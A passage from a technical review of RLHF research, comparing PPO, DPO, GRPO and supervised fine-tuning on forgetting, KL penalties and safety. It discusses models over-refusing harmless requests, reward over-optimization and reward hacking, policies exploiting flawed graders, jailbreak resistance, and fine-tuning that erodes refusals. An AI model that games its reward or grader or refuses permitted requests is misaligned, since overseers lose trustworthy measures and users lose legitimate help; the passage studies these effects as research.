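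Some of the losses here were in safety rather than general ability. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell by 5.9 points with DPO and by another 1.7 with PPO, as training concentrated on other goals. PPO also lowered the score slightly at 70 billion parameters but raised it at 405 billion.

Lambert and colleagues also tested more directly whether safety training reduces general ability, by repeating the supervised stage without the safety data. That data made up about 111,000 of the 939,000 training prompts and included both harmful and harmless requests.

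| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 |

On the 11 non-safety tests, the model trained with safety data averaged 57.1 and the model trained without it averaged 56.5. The safety data may have lowered the mathematics score by about a point, but it did not lower ability overall. This is the cleanest of these comparisons because only the safety data was removed, although this also left one model with less training. However, the comparison tested safety data in supervised fine-tuning, and a safety reward in PPO could have a different effect.

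For *Olmo 3*, a later family of open models, developers ran the same final stage of reinforcement learning on both a supervised model and a DPO model, using a variant of GRPO with mostly checkable rewards. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the two ended with similar scores on tests that the rewards targeted directly. On tests that reinforcement learning did not improve, such as a rating of general chat, the DPO model often started ahead and kept its lead. Abilities that the rewards did not target thus seem to have depended more on the earlier stages than on reinforcement learning.

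Safety in these models also comes mostly from an early stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers to two sets of harmful prompts. On SORRY-Bench, the rate was 39.0% for the pretrained model, 3.0% after the supervised stage of the ordinary chat version and 3.9% after its final reinforcement learning. On AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. DPO made the models less safe. On SORRY-Bench, later reinforcement learning reversed only part of this effect in the chat version, but in the reasoning version it brought the rate down to 7.6%, below the 8.9% measured after the supervised stage. If learning to refuse reduces such a model's general ability, most of the loss should therefore occur in the supervised stage, and comparing scores before and after reinforcement learning would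 not show it.

A different approach is to remove harmful influences from the training data instead of adding refusals. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested this, without PPO, on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate of one automated attack on the model's safeguards fell from 47.7% to 37.0%. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 19.8 to 22.4, and IFEval rose from 37.2 to 46.1. Deleting examples at random raised the two ability scores almost as much, to 21.3 and 45.2, but made the model no safer. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that the model became safer with no visible loss of general ability.

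### Why the results differ

Model size explains less of the change in general ability than Anthropic's results suggest. In the InstructGPT experiments, the largest model lost the most. Between GPT-3 and the PPO model, the few-shot SQuADv2 score fell by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The translation score fell by 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4 points at the same sizes. For the two smaller models, most of the SQuADv2 loss was already present in the supervised version. Uneven tuning may have contributed to the differences between sizes, because Ouyang and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates for the smaller models but could try only two for the largest.

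The result also depends on the form of the test. In the InstructGPT table, the PPO model did worse than the supervised one on five of the six tests that require a written answer (SQuADv2, DROP, QuAC, translation and WSC) and scored almost the same on the sixth, news summaries. It did slightly better on all three multiple-choice tests.

A change in style could produce much of this pattern. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC use a score called F1, which rewards overlap with a reference answer:

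F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference answer is "25 to 44", a model that writes exactly that scores 1. A model that writes "That would be people aged 25 to 44" is just as correct but scores 2 × 3 / (8 + 3), or 0.55. PPO trained InstructGPT to write for people, who may prefer the full sentence. But the worked examples in the prompt showed the expected form, so a customer who needed short answers for a database would still be worse off.

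Anthropic's tests were mostly multiple-choice, which may be one reason for its better results. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer from memory. But they did improve on Lambada, even though it also requires the model to supply a word.

The same model can score differently on the same test. Lambert and colleagues report an MMLU score of 65.9 for their supervised 8-billion-parameter model in one comparison and 62.1 in another, presumably because they changed the prompt or the scoring. That gap is larger than any change PPO made to the model's scores, so a reported drop of two or three points means little unless both measurements used the same settings.

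The training data and the reward probably account for much of the remaining disagreement. Only about 18% of InstructGPT's prompts asked for classification or question answering, while about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so little of the reward depended on the model keeping its ability to find a short answer in a paragraph. Tülu 3's PPO stage rewarded correct mathematics, and the model's mathematics improved. When Lambert and colleagues instead ran PPO on an early version of their model, with a learned reward model for general answer quality, the average score fell slightly, from 55.7 to 54.5 in one run and to 55.5 in another.

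Studies also disagree because they compare PPO models with different baselines. On MATH, the largest Tülu 3 model scored 7.4 points higher after PPO than the DPO version, but only 3.9 points higher than the supervised one. On HumanEval, the 8-billion-parameter model's score did not fall during PPO, but it ended 2.3 points lower than after the supervised stage. The InstructGPT, Anthropic and GPT-4 comparisons all start from the pretrained model, so they include the effect of learning to follow instructions. To isolate any loss of ability caused by safety training in PPO, researchers would need to run the same ability tests on two models whose training differed only in the safety reward. Anthropic trained helpful-only models as well as helpful and harmless ones, but its main benchmark comparison was between the helpful and harmless models and the pretrained ones.

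Finally, whether ability falls can depend on how many attempts the model gets. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured the share of mathematics competition problems that Tülu 3.1, a successor that used GRPO instead of PPO, solved at least once in a given number of tries. After reinforcement learning, the model did better than before with 16 tries but worse with 256.

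General ability can fall when training concentrates a model's probability on fewer approaches. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. It has a 28% chance of solving each one within 16 tries, and a 99% chance within 256. After training, it solves the first problem half of the time and the second never. Its average over the two problems is then about 50% with either number of tries, which is a gain at 16 tries and a loss at 256. A researcher who samples hundreds of answers to find one correct proof might therefore be better off with the earlier model, even though a user who asks once would notice only the improvement. Bai and colleagues looked for a similar reversal in their 52-billion-parameter coding model, using the best sampling settings for each version, and found none with up to 100 tries.

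## Does a stronger KL penalty protect general ability?

Raising the KL penalty's coefficient β sometimes preserves general ability, but it usually lowers the reward too, and it did not restore the abilities InstructGPT had lost. Researchers have tried it on several models because the penalty is meant to keep a model near its starting point.

### Raising β in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model with a range of KL penalty coefficients, without mixing in pretraining text, and tracked its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. The highest coefficient was 2.0, a hundred times the default. At that setting, a KL divergence of 0.5 cancels one point of reward, compared with a divergence of 50 at the default. Even then, neither score fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply.

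The choice of reference model does not explain this failure. At this size, most of the SQuADv2 loss was already present after supervised training, so a penalty that kept the policy close to a supervised model would have preserved most of that loss. But in this test the researchers measured divergence from the pretrained GPT-3, which had not lost the ability. They reported similar results with either reference.

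Labelers preferred a much weaker penalty. In a separate test that did include pretraining text, they rated answers highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02. They gave poor ratings both when β was 2 and when there was no penalty. A developer who set β by these ratings would choose a value far too low to restore reading comprehension.

The experiment covers one small model, two reading tests and a reward for helpfulness. It shows that a strong penalty can fail to protect general ability, but a different model or reward might give another result.

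### Where a stronger penalty helped

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that a stronger KL penalty partly protected general ability. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on example conversations, then ran PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They compared each PPO model with the model just before RLHF, so the losses in ability they measured exclude the effect of instruction tuning. The tests covered common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

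Among KL penalties (β) of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the larger values recovered part of the lost general ability but reduced the reward. Runs with β below 0.05 collapsed before they reached their best reward, so they did not allow a fair comparison. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a much better trade-off between ability and reward. A weakness of the comparison is that it measures success by a reward model's score, which a policy can inflate without giving better answers.

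The benefit was clearer in an experiment on safety. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a GRPO-style algorithm without a reward model. The researchers had noticed that chat models generate text with more confidence when refusing a harmful request than when complying, so they rewarded confident answers. They trained on 15,000 unlabeled prompts, then attacked the model with 20 kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

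Before this training, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters resisted 84.3% of the attacks. With the KL penalty weight β at 0.0001, it resisted 99.7%, but its score fell by 5.6 points on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard and by 3.7 on the programming test HumanEval. With β at 0.005, it still resisted 98.3%, and its scores were slightly higher than before training, rising from 70.9 to 71.6 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 59.1 to 61.3 on HumanEval. With β at 0.01, the penalty limited the safety training, and resistance dropped to 93.6%.

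A moderate penalty therefore prevented the loss but reduced resistance by 1.4 percentage points. Shen and colleagues suggested that the weakly penalised model had overfitted to patterns of refusal, and they saw another model begin to refuse some harmless questions late in training. A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer on benchmarks, so the penalty may have reduced over-refusal more than it protected knowledge or reasoning.

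### Why the penalty can miss the damage

The InstructGPT result probably arose because the penalty covers only answers to the training prompts, which were more than 96% English. If an update makes the model worse at translating French but leaves those answers unchanged, the penalty is zero however large β is.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* expresses this with a standard approximation for small changes:

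average KL on training prompts ≈ ½ × uᵀFu

Here u is the change in the model's parameters, and F is a matrix that records how strongly each direction of change affects the answers to the training prompts. Suppose there are only two directions, and F gives them weights of 100 and 0.01. A step of 0.1 in the first direction produces a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5. A step of 1 in the second direction, ten times as long, produces a divergence of only 0.005. If translation depends mainly on the second direction, training can damage it while incurring almost no penalty. Raising β multiplies the penalty for both steps by the same factor, so the penalty for the second is still a hundred times smaller.

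Moving in the second direction also has little effect on the reward, since it barely changes the answers being scored. The formula therefore explains why the penalty would not stop such damage, but the damage must have another cause. It may be that the same parameters serve many tasks.

Even on the training prompts, the penalty gives only a weak guarantee. For any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not, such as being correct, the same paper gives the limit

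change in how often it occurs ≤ √(KL / 2)

A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. A divergence of 2 allows a change of up to 100 points, so the limit no longer excludes any change. The limit also applies only to the prompts and format used to measure the divergence, so a penalty calculated in a special training format does not limit changes in ordinary chat.

Adding pretraining text did restore both reading scores on the small InstructGPT model, which fits this explanation. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data was critical for keeping the model's earlier abilities. A more direct test would calculate the penalty on translation and reading prompts too, which none of these three studies did. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence on training prompts predicts forgetting across training methods, but adding that divergence to the reward as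 a penalty will not necessarily prevent forgetting.

### Reward over-optimization

Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to InstructGPT mainly to limit over-optimization, rather than to preserve old abilities. In over-optimization, a policy keeps raising its score from the reward model while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this problem in a setting closely based on InstructGPT in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

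Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, came from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a policy to raise the proxy score. Throughout training, they also recorded the gold score, which PPO never used.

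At first both scores rose. Then the gold score began to fall while the proxy score continued to climb. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under PPO closely followed

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The first term is the gain from following the proxy, and the second is the growing cost of its errors. The score peaks when log d = a/b − 1. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.5 for b, the peak is 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7.4. By a divergence of about 55, the policy has lost the entire gain.

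Larger proxy models had a smaller b and nearly the same a. In the invented example, reducing b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of about 20. A better reward model lets a policy improve more and move further from its starting point before its answers get worse. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from PPO, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for a smaller policy.

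A similar curve appears without PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

The fall probably happens because the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if the better answers in the comparisons were usually longer, the proxy may learn to reward length even when it no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other InstructGPT experiments write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

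### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues then repeated PPO with KL penalties of different strengths. At any given distance from the initial policy, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. It also made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as if the researchers had stopped training earlier. They therefore left the penalty out of all their other PPO experiments.

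They warned that this finding might depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slowed the drift from the initial policy. It seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty did, though they did not know why.

If the penalty works like early stopping, a developer could get much the same result by saving the model at intervals and choosing the version with the best answers. The penalty is still convenient because it can stop the drift without constant human checks. But the experiment did not measure forgetting or safety directly. The gold score approximates labelers' preferences on customers' requests, so a model could keep a high gold score while losing its ability to translate.

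Two later experiments with PPO seem more favourable to the penalty. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the policy's win rate against other answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with a penalty than without one. Both results fit the early-stopping account, since a run with little or no penalty may have trained past its peak. PPO no longer needed a penalty when it used the second paper's pessimistic reward model, which had learned to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers.

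More selective restraints may work better than a KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but applies equally in every direction. Its method instead suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a higher gold score with this method than with any KL penalty tested. The KL penalty runs all used a variant of GRPO.

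*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises the size of the training gradient and compares this with using a fixed reference model or a periodically replaced one. With the most accurate reward model, the replaced reference did slightly better than the gradient penalty. This gives some support to DeepSeek-R1's moving reference as a way to get good answers when training with a reward model, but the comparison did not test whether the trained model kept its earlier abilities.

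### Training with little or no penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a method derived from GRPO, uses a program to check each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The paper also argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also sets β to 0, citing earlier evidence that the penalty can hurt when the reward is exact.

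The KL penalty made little difference to mathematics scores in two studies. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% with a penalty and 54.0% without one. *AGPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a relative of GRPO. The model scored 77.2% on the MATH benchmark with no penalty, 76.8% with β at 0.0005 and 76.3% with β at 0.001, although very long runs without a penalty eventually got worse. Both comparisons used only mathematics tests, so they did not measure safety or forgetting. Removing the penalty can also harm performance on the target task. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed without a penalty, and a β of 0.0001 prevented the collapse.

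Two studies tested abilities outside the training task, and their results conflict. *APO* (2025) used GRPO to train a model that handles both images and text. Training without the KL penalty improved visual mathematics more, but training with it led to consistently better results on general benchmarks.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from a KL penalty. They used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the average fall in accuracy across the other two tasks, as well as the MATH benchmark and two safety datasets. Results were similar with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.05 and with no penalty (β = 0), except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

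One reason may be that there was little forgetting to prevent. In the main GRPO results for the two largest models, average accuracy on the other tests fell by no more than 0.2 points in five of six cases. In the sixth, Llama trained on IFEval, it fell by 3.4 points, and this was the combination where the penalty made a difference. But the average covers both safety and ability, so a gain in one could offset a loss in the other. The models were also rewarded for correct answers, and rewarding refusals might cause more damage.

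There is even less evidence about safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards improved reasoning without making models less safe. This result supports the training method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied the penalty's strength, β, directly, in training designed to make safe behaviour survive later fine-tuning. Among settings that preserved the helpfulness reward, a weaker penalty left the model safer after the later fine-tuning. A stronger penalty restricted the policy too much for it to find behaviour that would last. This experiment concerned the forgetting of safety training, so it does not show how a weak penalty affects knowledge or reasoning.

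A strong penalty can also preserve the reference model's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this in a small, controlled experiment in which a grader accepted both correct answers and certain wrong ones that exploited its flaws. In one setting, GRPO-style training without a penalty made the model rely less on the exploits. Raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the model back towards its original mixture of correct answers and exploits. Niu and colleagues raised the same objection to the penalty in safety training.

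## Does PPO preserve more than supervised fine-tuning or DPO?

Reinforcement learning usually preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does, at least when the new task has checkable answers. Most of the evidence comes from GRPO, though, and none of the main experiments trained a model to refuse harmful requests. Better-chosen settings can also remove much of supervised fine-tuning's disadvantage. Evidence comparing PPO with DPO is thinner and doesn't show that either preserves more.

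### A comparison at equal skill

A model may forget less only because it learned less, so a fair comparison has to account for how much each model learned. *RL's Razor* trained dozens of models with each method under different settings. It plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on older, unrelated tasks, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

The researchers trained a Qwen 2.5 chat model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They then tested it on older tasks, including general knowledge (MMLU), following precise instructions (IFEval) and Python programming (HumanEval). They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. None of these tasks concerned safety.

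The reinforcement learning runs on language models used GRPO, with a reward based only on success and no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts, and stronger models wrote the correct answers for mathematics and chemistry.

As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on older tasks barely changed. The supervised models reached similar skill only by losing earlier ability. The loss was worst when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp fall in scores on other tasks. Larger supervised models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, also lost a good deal of earlier ability when they reached high accuracy in chemistry.

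The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was

average over new-task prompts of KL(original model ‖ trained model)

In the language model experiments, a curve based on the divergence KL(original model ‖ trained model) accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a much smaller experiment, a simple network that could already classify pictures of clothing learned to tell even digits from odd ones. There, a curve based on the same divergence accounted for 96% of the variation, and the opposite direction, KL(trained model ‖ original model), which PPO's penalty uses, accounted for 93%. Measures of how far the network's parameters had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%.

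The researchers also tested the explanation directly on the digit task. For a picture of a 4, the network could name any even digit and still be right, so many sets of labels were equally correct. They calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In another test, a supervised model trained on the answers of a reinforcement-learning model matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that the training answers matter more than the algorithm.

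### Why learning from its own answers may change a model less

GRPO and PPO are on-policy methods, meaning they train a model on answers it has just produced. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses answers from another source, which may be very unlike what the model would write.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time, explains its objection 30% of the time and refuses curtly 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for either kind of refusal and 0 for compliance. If training discards the compliant answers and keeps the rest in proportion, the model will explain its objection 75% of the time and refuse curtly 25%. *RL's Razor* proves that, of all policies that always earn the reward, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. The divergence is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. A supervised model that learned only curt refusals would be just as safe, but its divergence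 would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

The smallest possible divergence depends on how often the original model already earned the reward:

minimum KL = −log(original probability of a rewarded answer)

If the model had refused only 1% of the time, the minimum would be 4.6. On-policy training can therefore avoid unnecessary change, but it can't reduce the change that the new behaviour requires. Similarly, in a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

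*RL's Razor* also proves that policy gradient training converges to the closest policy that always earns the reward, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The paper's appendix extends the argument to PPO, because replacing raw rewards with advantages does not change the average direction of the update. The paper reports no PPO experiments.

The argument is weaker still when the reward comes from a learned model. With a reward of 1 or 0, a policy that always succeeds can't increase its reward, but a learned reward model gives graded scores, so the policy can keep moving towards whatever style scores highest. This may be one reason the PPO version of InstructGPT did worse on reading tests than the supervised version.

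*RL's Razor* compared four methods on the chemistry task to test whether on-policy answers were responsible for the benefit. GRPO, which learns from the model's own correct and incorrect answers, preserved earlier abilities well, as did a simpler method that learned only from the model's own correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning did not, and neither did SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers. This suggests that DPO might also forget more than PPO, but SimPO lacks the reference model that DPO uses to limit how far the model changes, so the two could behave differently.

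### Replications and challenges

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the GRPO runs described earlier with supervised fine-tuning. They trained the supervised models on correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points. "Lost" is the average drop on tasks the models weren't trained on, including two safety tests, so a negative number is a gain.

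| Model | New task | SFT gained | SFT lost | GRPO gained | GRPO lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

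GRPO gained more than supervised fine-tuning in three of the six cases and still lost almost nothing, so learning less cannot explain its smaller losses.

Chen and colleagues also tested how recent the training answers need to be. Supervised fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting when the model had written the answers before training began, but it caused little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. PPO collects new answers far more often than that, so it should keep this benefit even though it reuses each batch for a few steps.

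They found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, weaker than *RL's Razor* had found. For example, when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MMLU, learning from its own earlier answers produced less divergence than learning from the larger model's answers (39 against 48), but more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind earlier abilities, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

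The most serious challenge came in November 2026 from Joshi, Srebro and Malach, whose *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* argues that much of the reported forgetting comes from poorly chosen settings. They reran the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's score on MMLU and lost essentially none of the model's earlier abilities. They also compared two supervised runs on a tool-use task. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones, so a developer who looked only at the new task would have chosen the run that forgot more.

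Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate, which reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same skill on the new task. Smaller batches may explain the difference, because they allow more small steps in the same number of passes through the data. *RL's Razor* had also tried many settings and compared the best results, so the new finding does not directly overturn it. Joshi and colleagues mostly compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, another on-policy method, and found self-distillation less sensitive to its settings. On-policy training may therefore be safer for a developer who can't test many settings, even if a well-tuned supervised run would do as well.

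The source of the supervised answers also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model both learned from answers written by a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model showed forgetting on many more tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the supervised Qwen model outscored the models trained by reinforcement learning. This fits the KL explanation, since a model presumably has to change less to imitate a closely related model. Losses can still be large. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured an average fall of 33.2 points in general abilities after supervised fine-tuning.

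*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tested models on problems unlike those in training, during supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, the usual order in RLHF. Reinforcement learning restored some of the ability lost during supervised fine-tuning, but the resulting models generally did not beat the best checkpoint from the supervised stage. A rise in scores during PPO may therefore be a partial recovery, and a developer could sometimes get the same benefit by ending supervised fine-tuning sooner.

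Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget a good deal when they learn several tasks in turn. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on a sequence of five tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may already have seen older ones in pretraining, which would make forgetting look milder. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 59.3% on the five tasks when tested on each one right after learning it, but 48.5% after training on all five. With supervised fine-tuning, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On 11 outside benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the supervised model 44.9%.

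GRPO still forgot less than supervised fine-tuning here, but it forgot a considerable amount. Luo and colleagues also dispute the KL law. They argue that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting well only when the new and old tasks are similar. The KL penalty has the same limitation.

### PPO and DPO on safety

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so if on-policy training reduces forgetting, DPO should forget more than PPO. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, DPO and several other methods on safety and factual accuracy. They started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had already been fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, then trained it further with each method on a mixture of ordinary and safety preferences.

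The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, as judged by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The first test set resembles the safety training data, and the other two come from different sources. In best-of-16, the supervised model generates 16 answers and PPO's reward model picks one, with no further training. KTO trains on answers marked only as good or bad, and ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term.

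| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

PPO and DPO were clearly the safest on the two unfamiliar sets, and DPO did somewhat better than PPO on two of the three sets. The supervised model was trained without safety data, so its poor results don't show that supervised fine-tuning teaches refusals badly. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety judgments.

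The results for factual accuracy are harder to use, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for PPO. A judge rated whether each answer was at least as accurate as a reference answer. On two unfamiliar sets of ordinary instructions, with little randomness in the sampling, the supervised model met that standard on 62.0% and 75.8% of answers, and DPO on 63.4% and 82.7%. One table puts PPO below both, at 58.9% and 74.5%, but the error rates in another table imply 65.7% and 84.2%, which would put it above both. Janiak and colleagues concluded that DPO and KTO were stronger than PPO on facts, but this holds only if the first table is correct. They also did not run standard tests of knowledge or reasoning before and after training.

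They also tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because above that level the model began to refuse many more harmless requests. They did not match the other methods to the same divergence, so the comparison does not show which method gives the most safety for a given divergence.

Lin and colleagues compared PPO, DPO and rejection sampling in the OpenLLaMA alignment-tax experiments described earlier. Rejection sampling balanced reward and retained ability better than DPO did. But they warned that the comparison was unfair to DPO, because they measured success by the reward model's score, which DPO does not directly optimise.

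### When training for a skill erodes safety

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can also forget that behavior and become less safe when it is trained for another skill. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study from Amazon, argues that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards largely avoids this.

Its theory starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The original model has several possible ways of answering a prompt. Each has a probability g of being correct and a probability s of being safe. Training multiplies the weight of each by w = exp(g/β), and the resulting change in safety is

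change in safety = covariance of s and w / average of w

where the averages are taken under the original model. The covariance is zero if correct answers are neither more nor less safe than incorrect ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 90% of both the correct and the incorrect ones are safe. Rewarding correctness then leaves safety at 90%. If 80% of the correct answers and 95% of the incorrect ones were safe, safety would start at 87.5% and fall towards 80% as the model became more accurate.

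This formula does not require a checkable reward, so a learned reward would also leave safety unchanged if its scores were unrelated to safety. The formula describes only the ideal policy, so in practice updates on mathematics problems could still damage refusals.

The experiments used about 1,400 unsafe prompts to compare Qwen 2.5 models before and after further training. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO or the related method REINFORCE++, not PPO. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

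The averages make reinforcement learning look safer than it was for some models. On the largest test set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, the only improvements came from a specialised mathematics model that had answered 62.6% of the prompts harmfully before training. The other four models trained by reinforcement learning became slightly less safe, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. The largest of these increases was in the 32-billion-parameter chat model, which also allows the most direct comparison with supervised fine-tuning:

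| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 81.6% | 13.3% | 9.9% |
| GRPO | 82.2% | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| SFT (s1.1) | 91.6% | 53.3% | 50.3% |
| SFT (OpenThinker) | 93.2% | 60.0% | 27.5% |

MATH500 and AIME 2024 are sets of competition mathematics problems. The supervised models became much less safe, but they also learned far more than the GRPO model, which hardly improved. The comparison therefore lacks the control for skill that made *RL's Razor* convincing. The models were also trained on different data. Data or settings can make a large difference even between supervised models, since OpenThinker scored higher than s1.1 in mathematics and gave roughly half as many harmful answers.

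*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* provides some evidence that the KL relationship also applies to safety. The researchers took models that had been through RLHF and trained them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. Scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the models moved further from their starting points, and larger models lost less.

Supervised fine-tuning can quickly erode refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that gave almost no harmful answers. Fine-tuning them on just 100 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%. Starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the harmful rate by 50% without further training, and a few safety examples could restore the refusals. The models apparently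 still recognised harmful requests but no longer refused them. They had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning or DPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals learned through PPO are equally fragile.

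## Does safety training weaken reasoning models?

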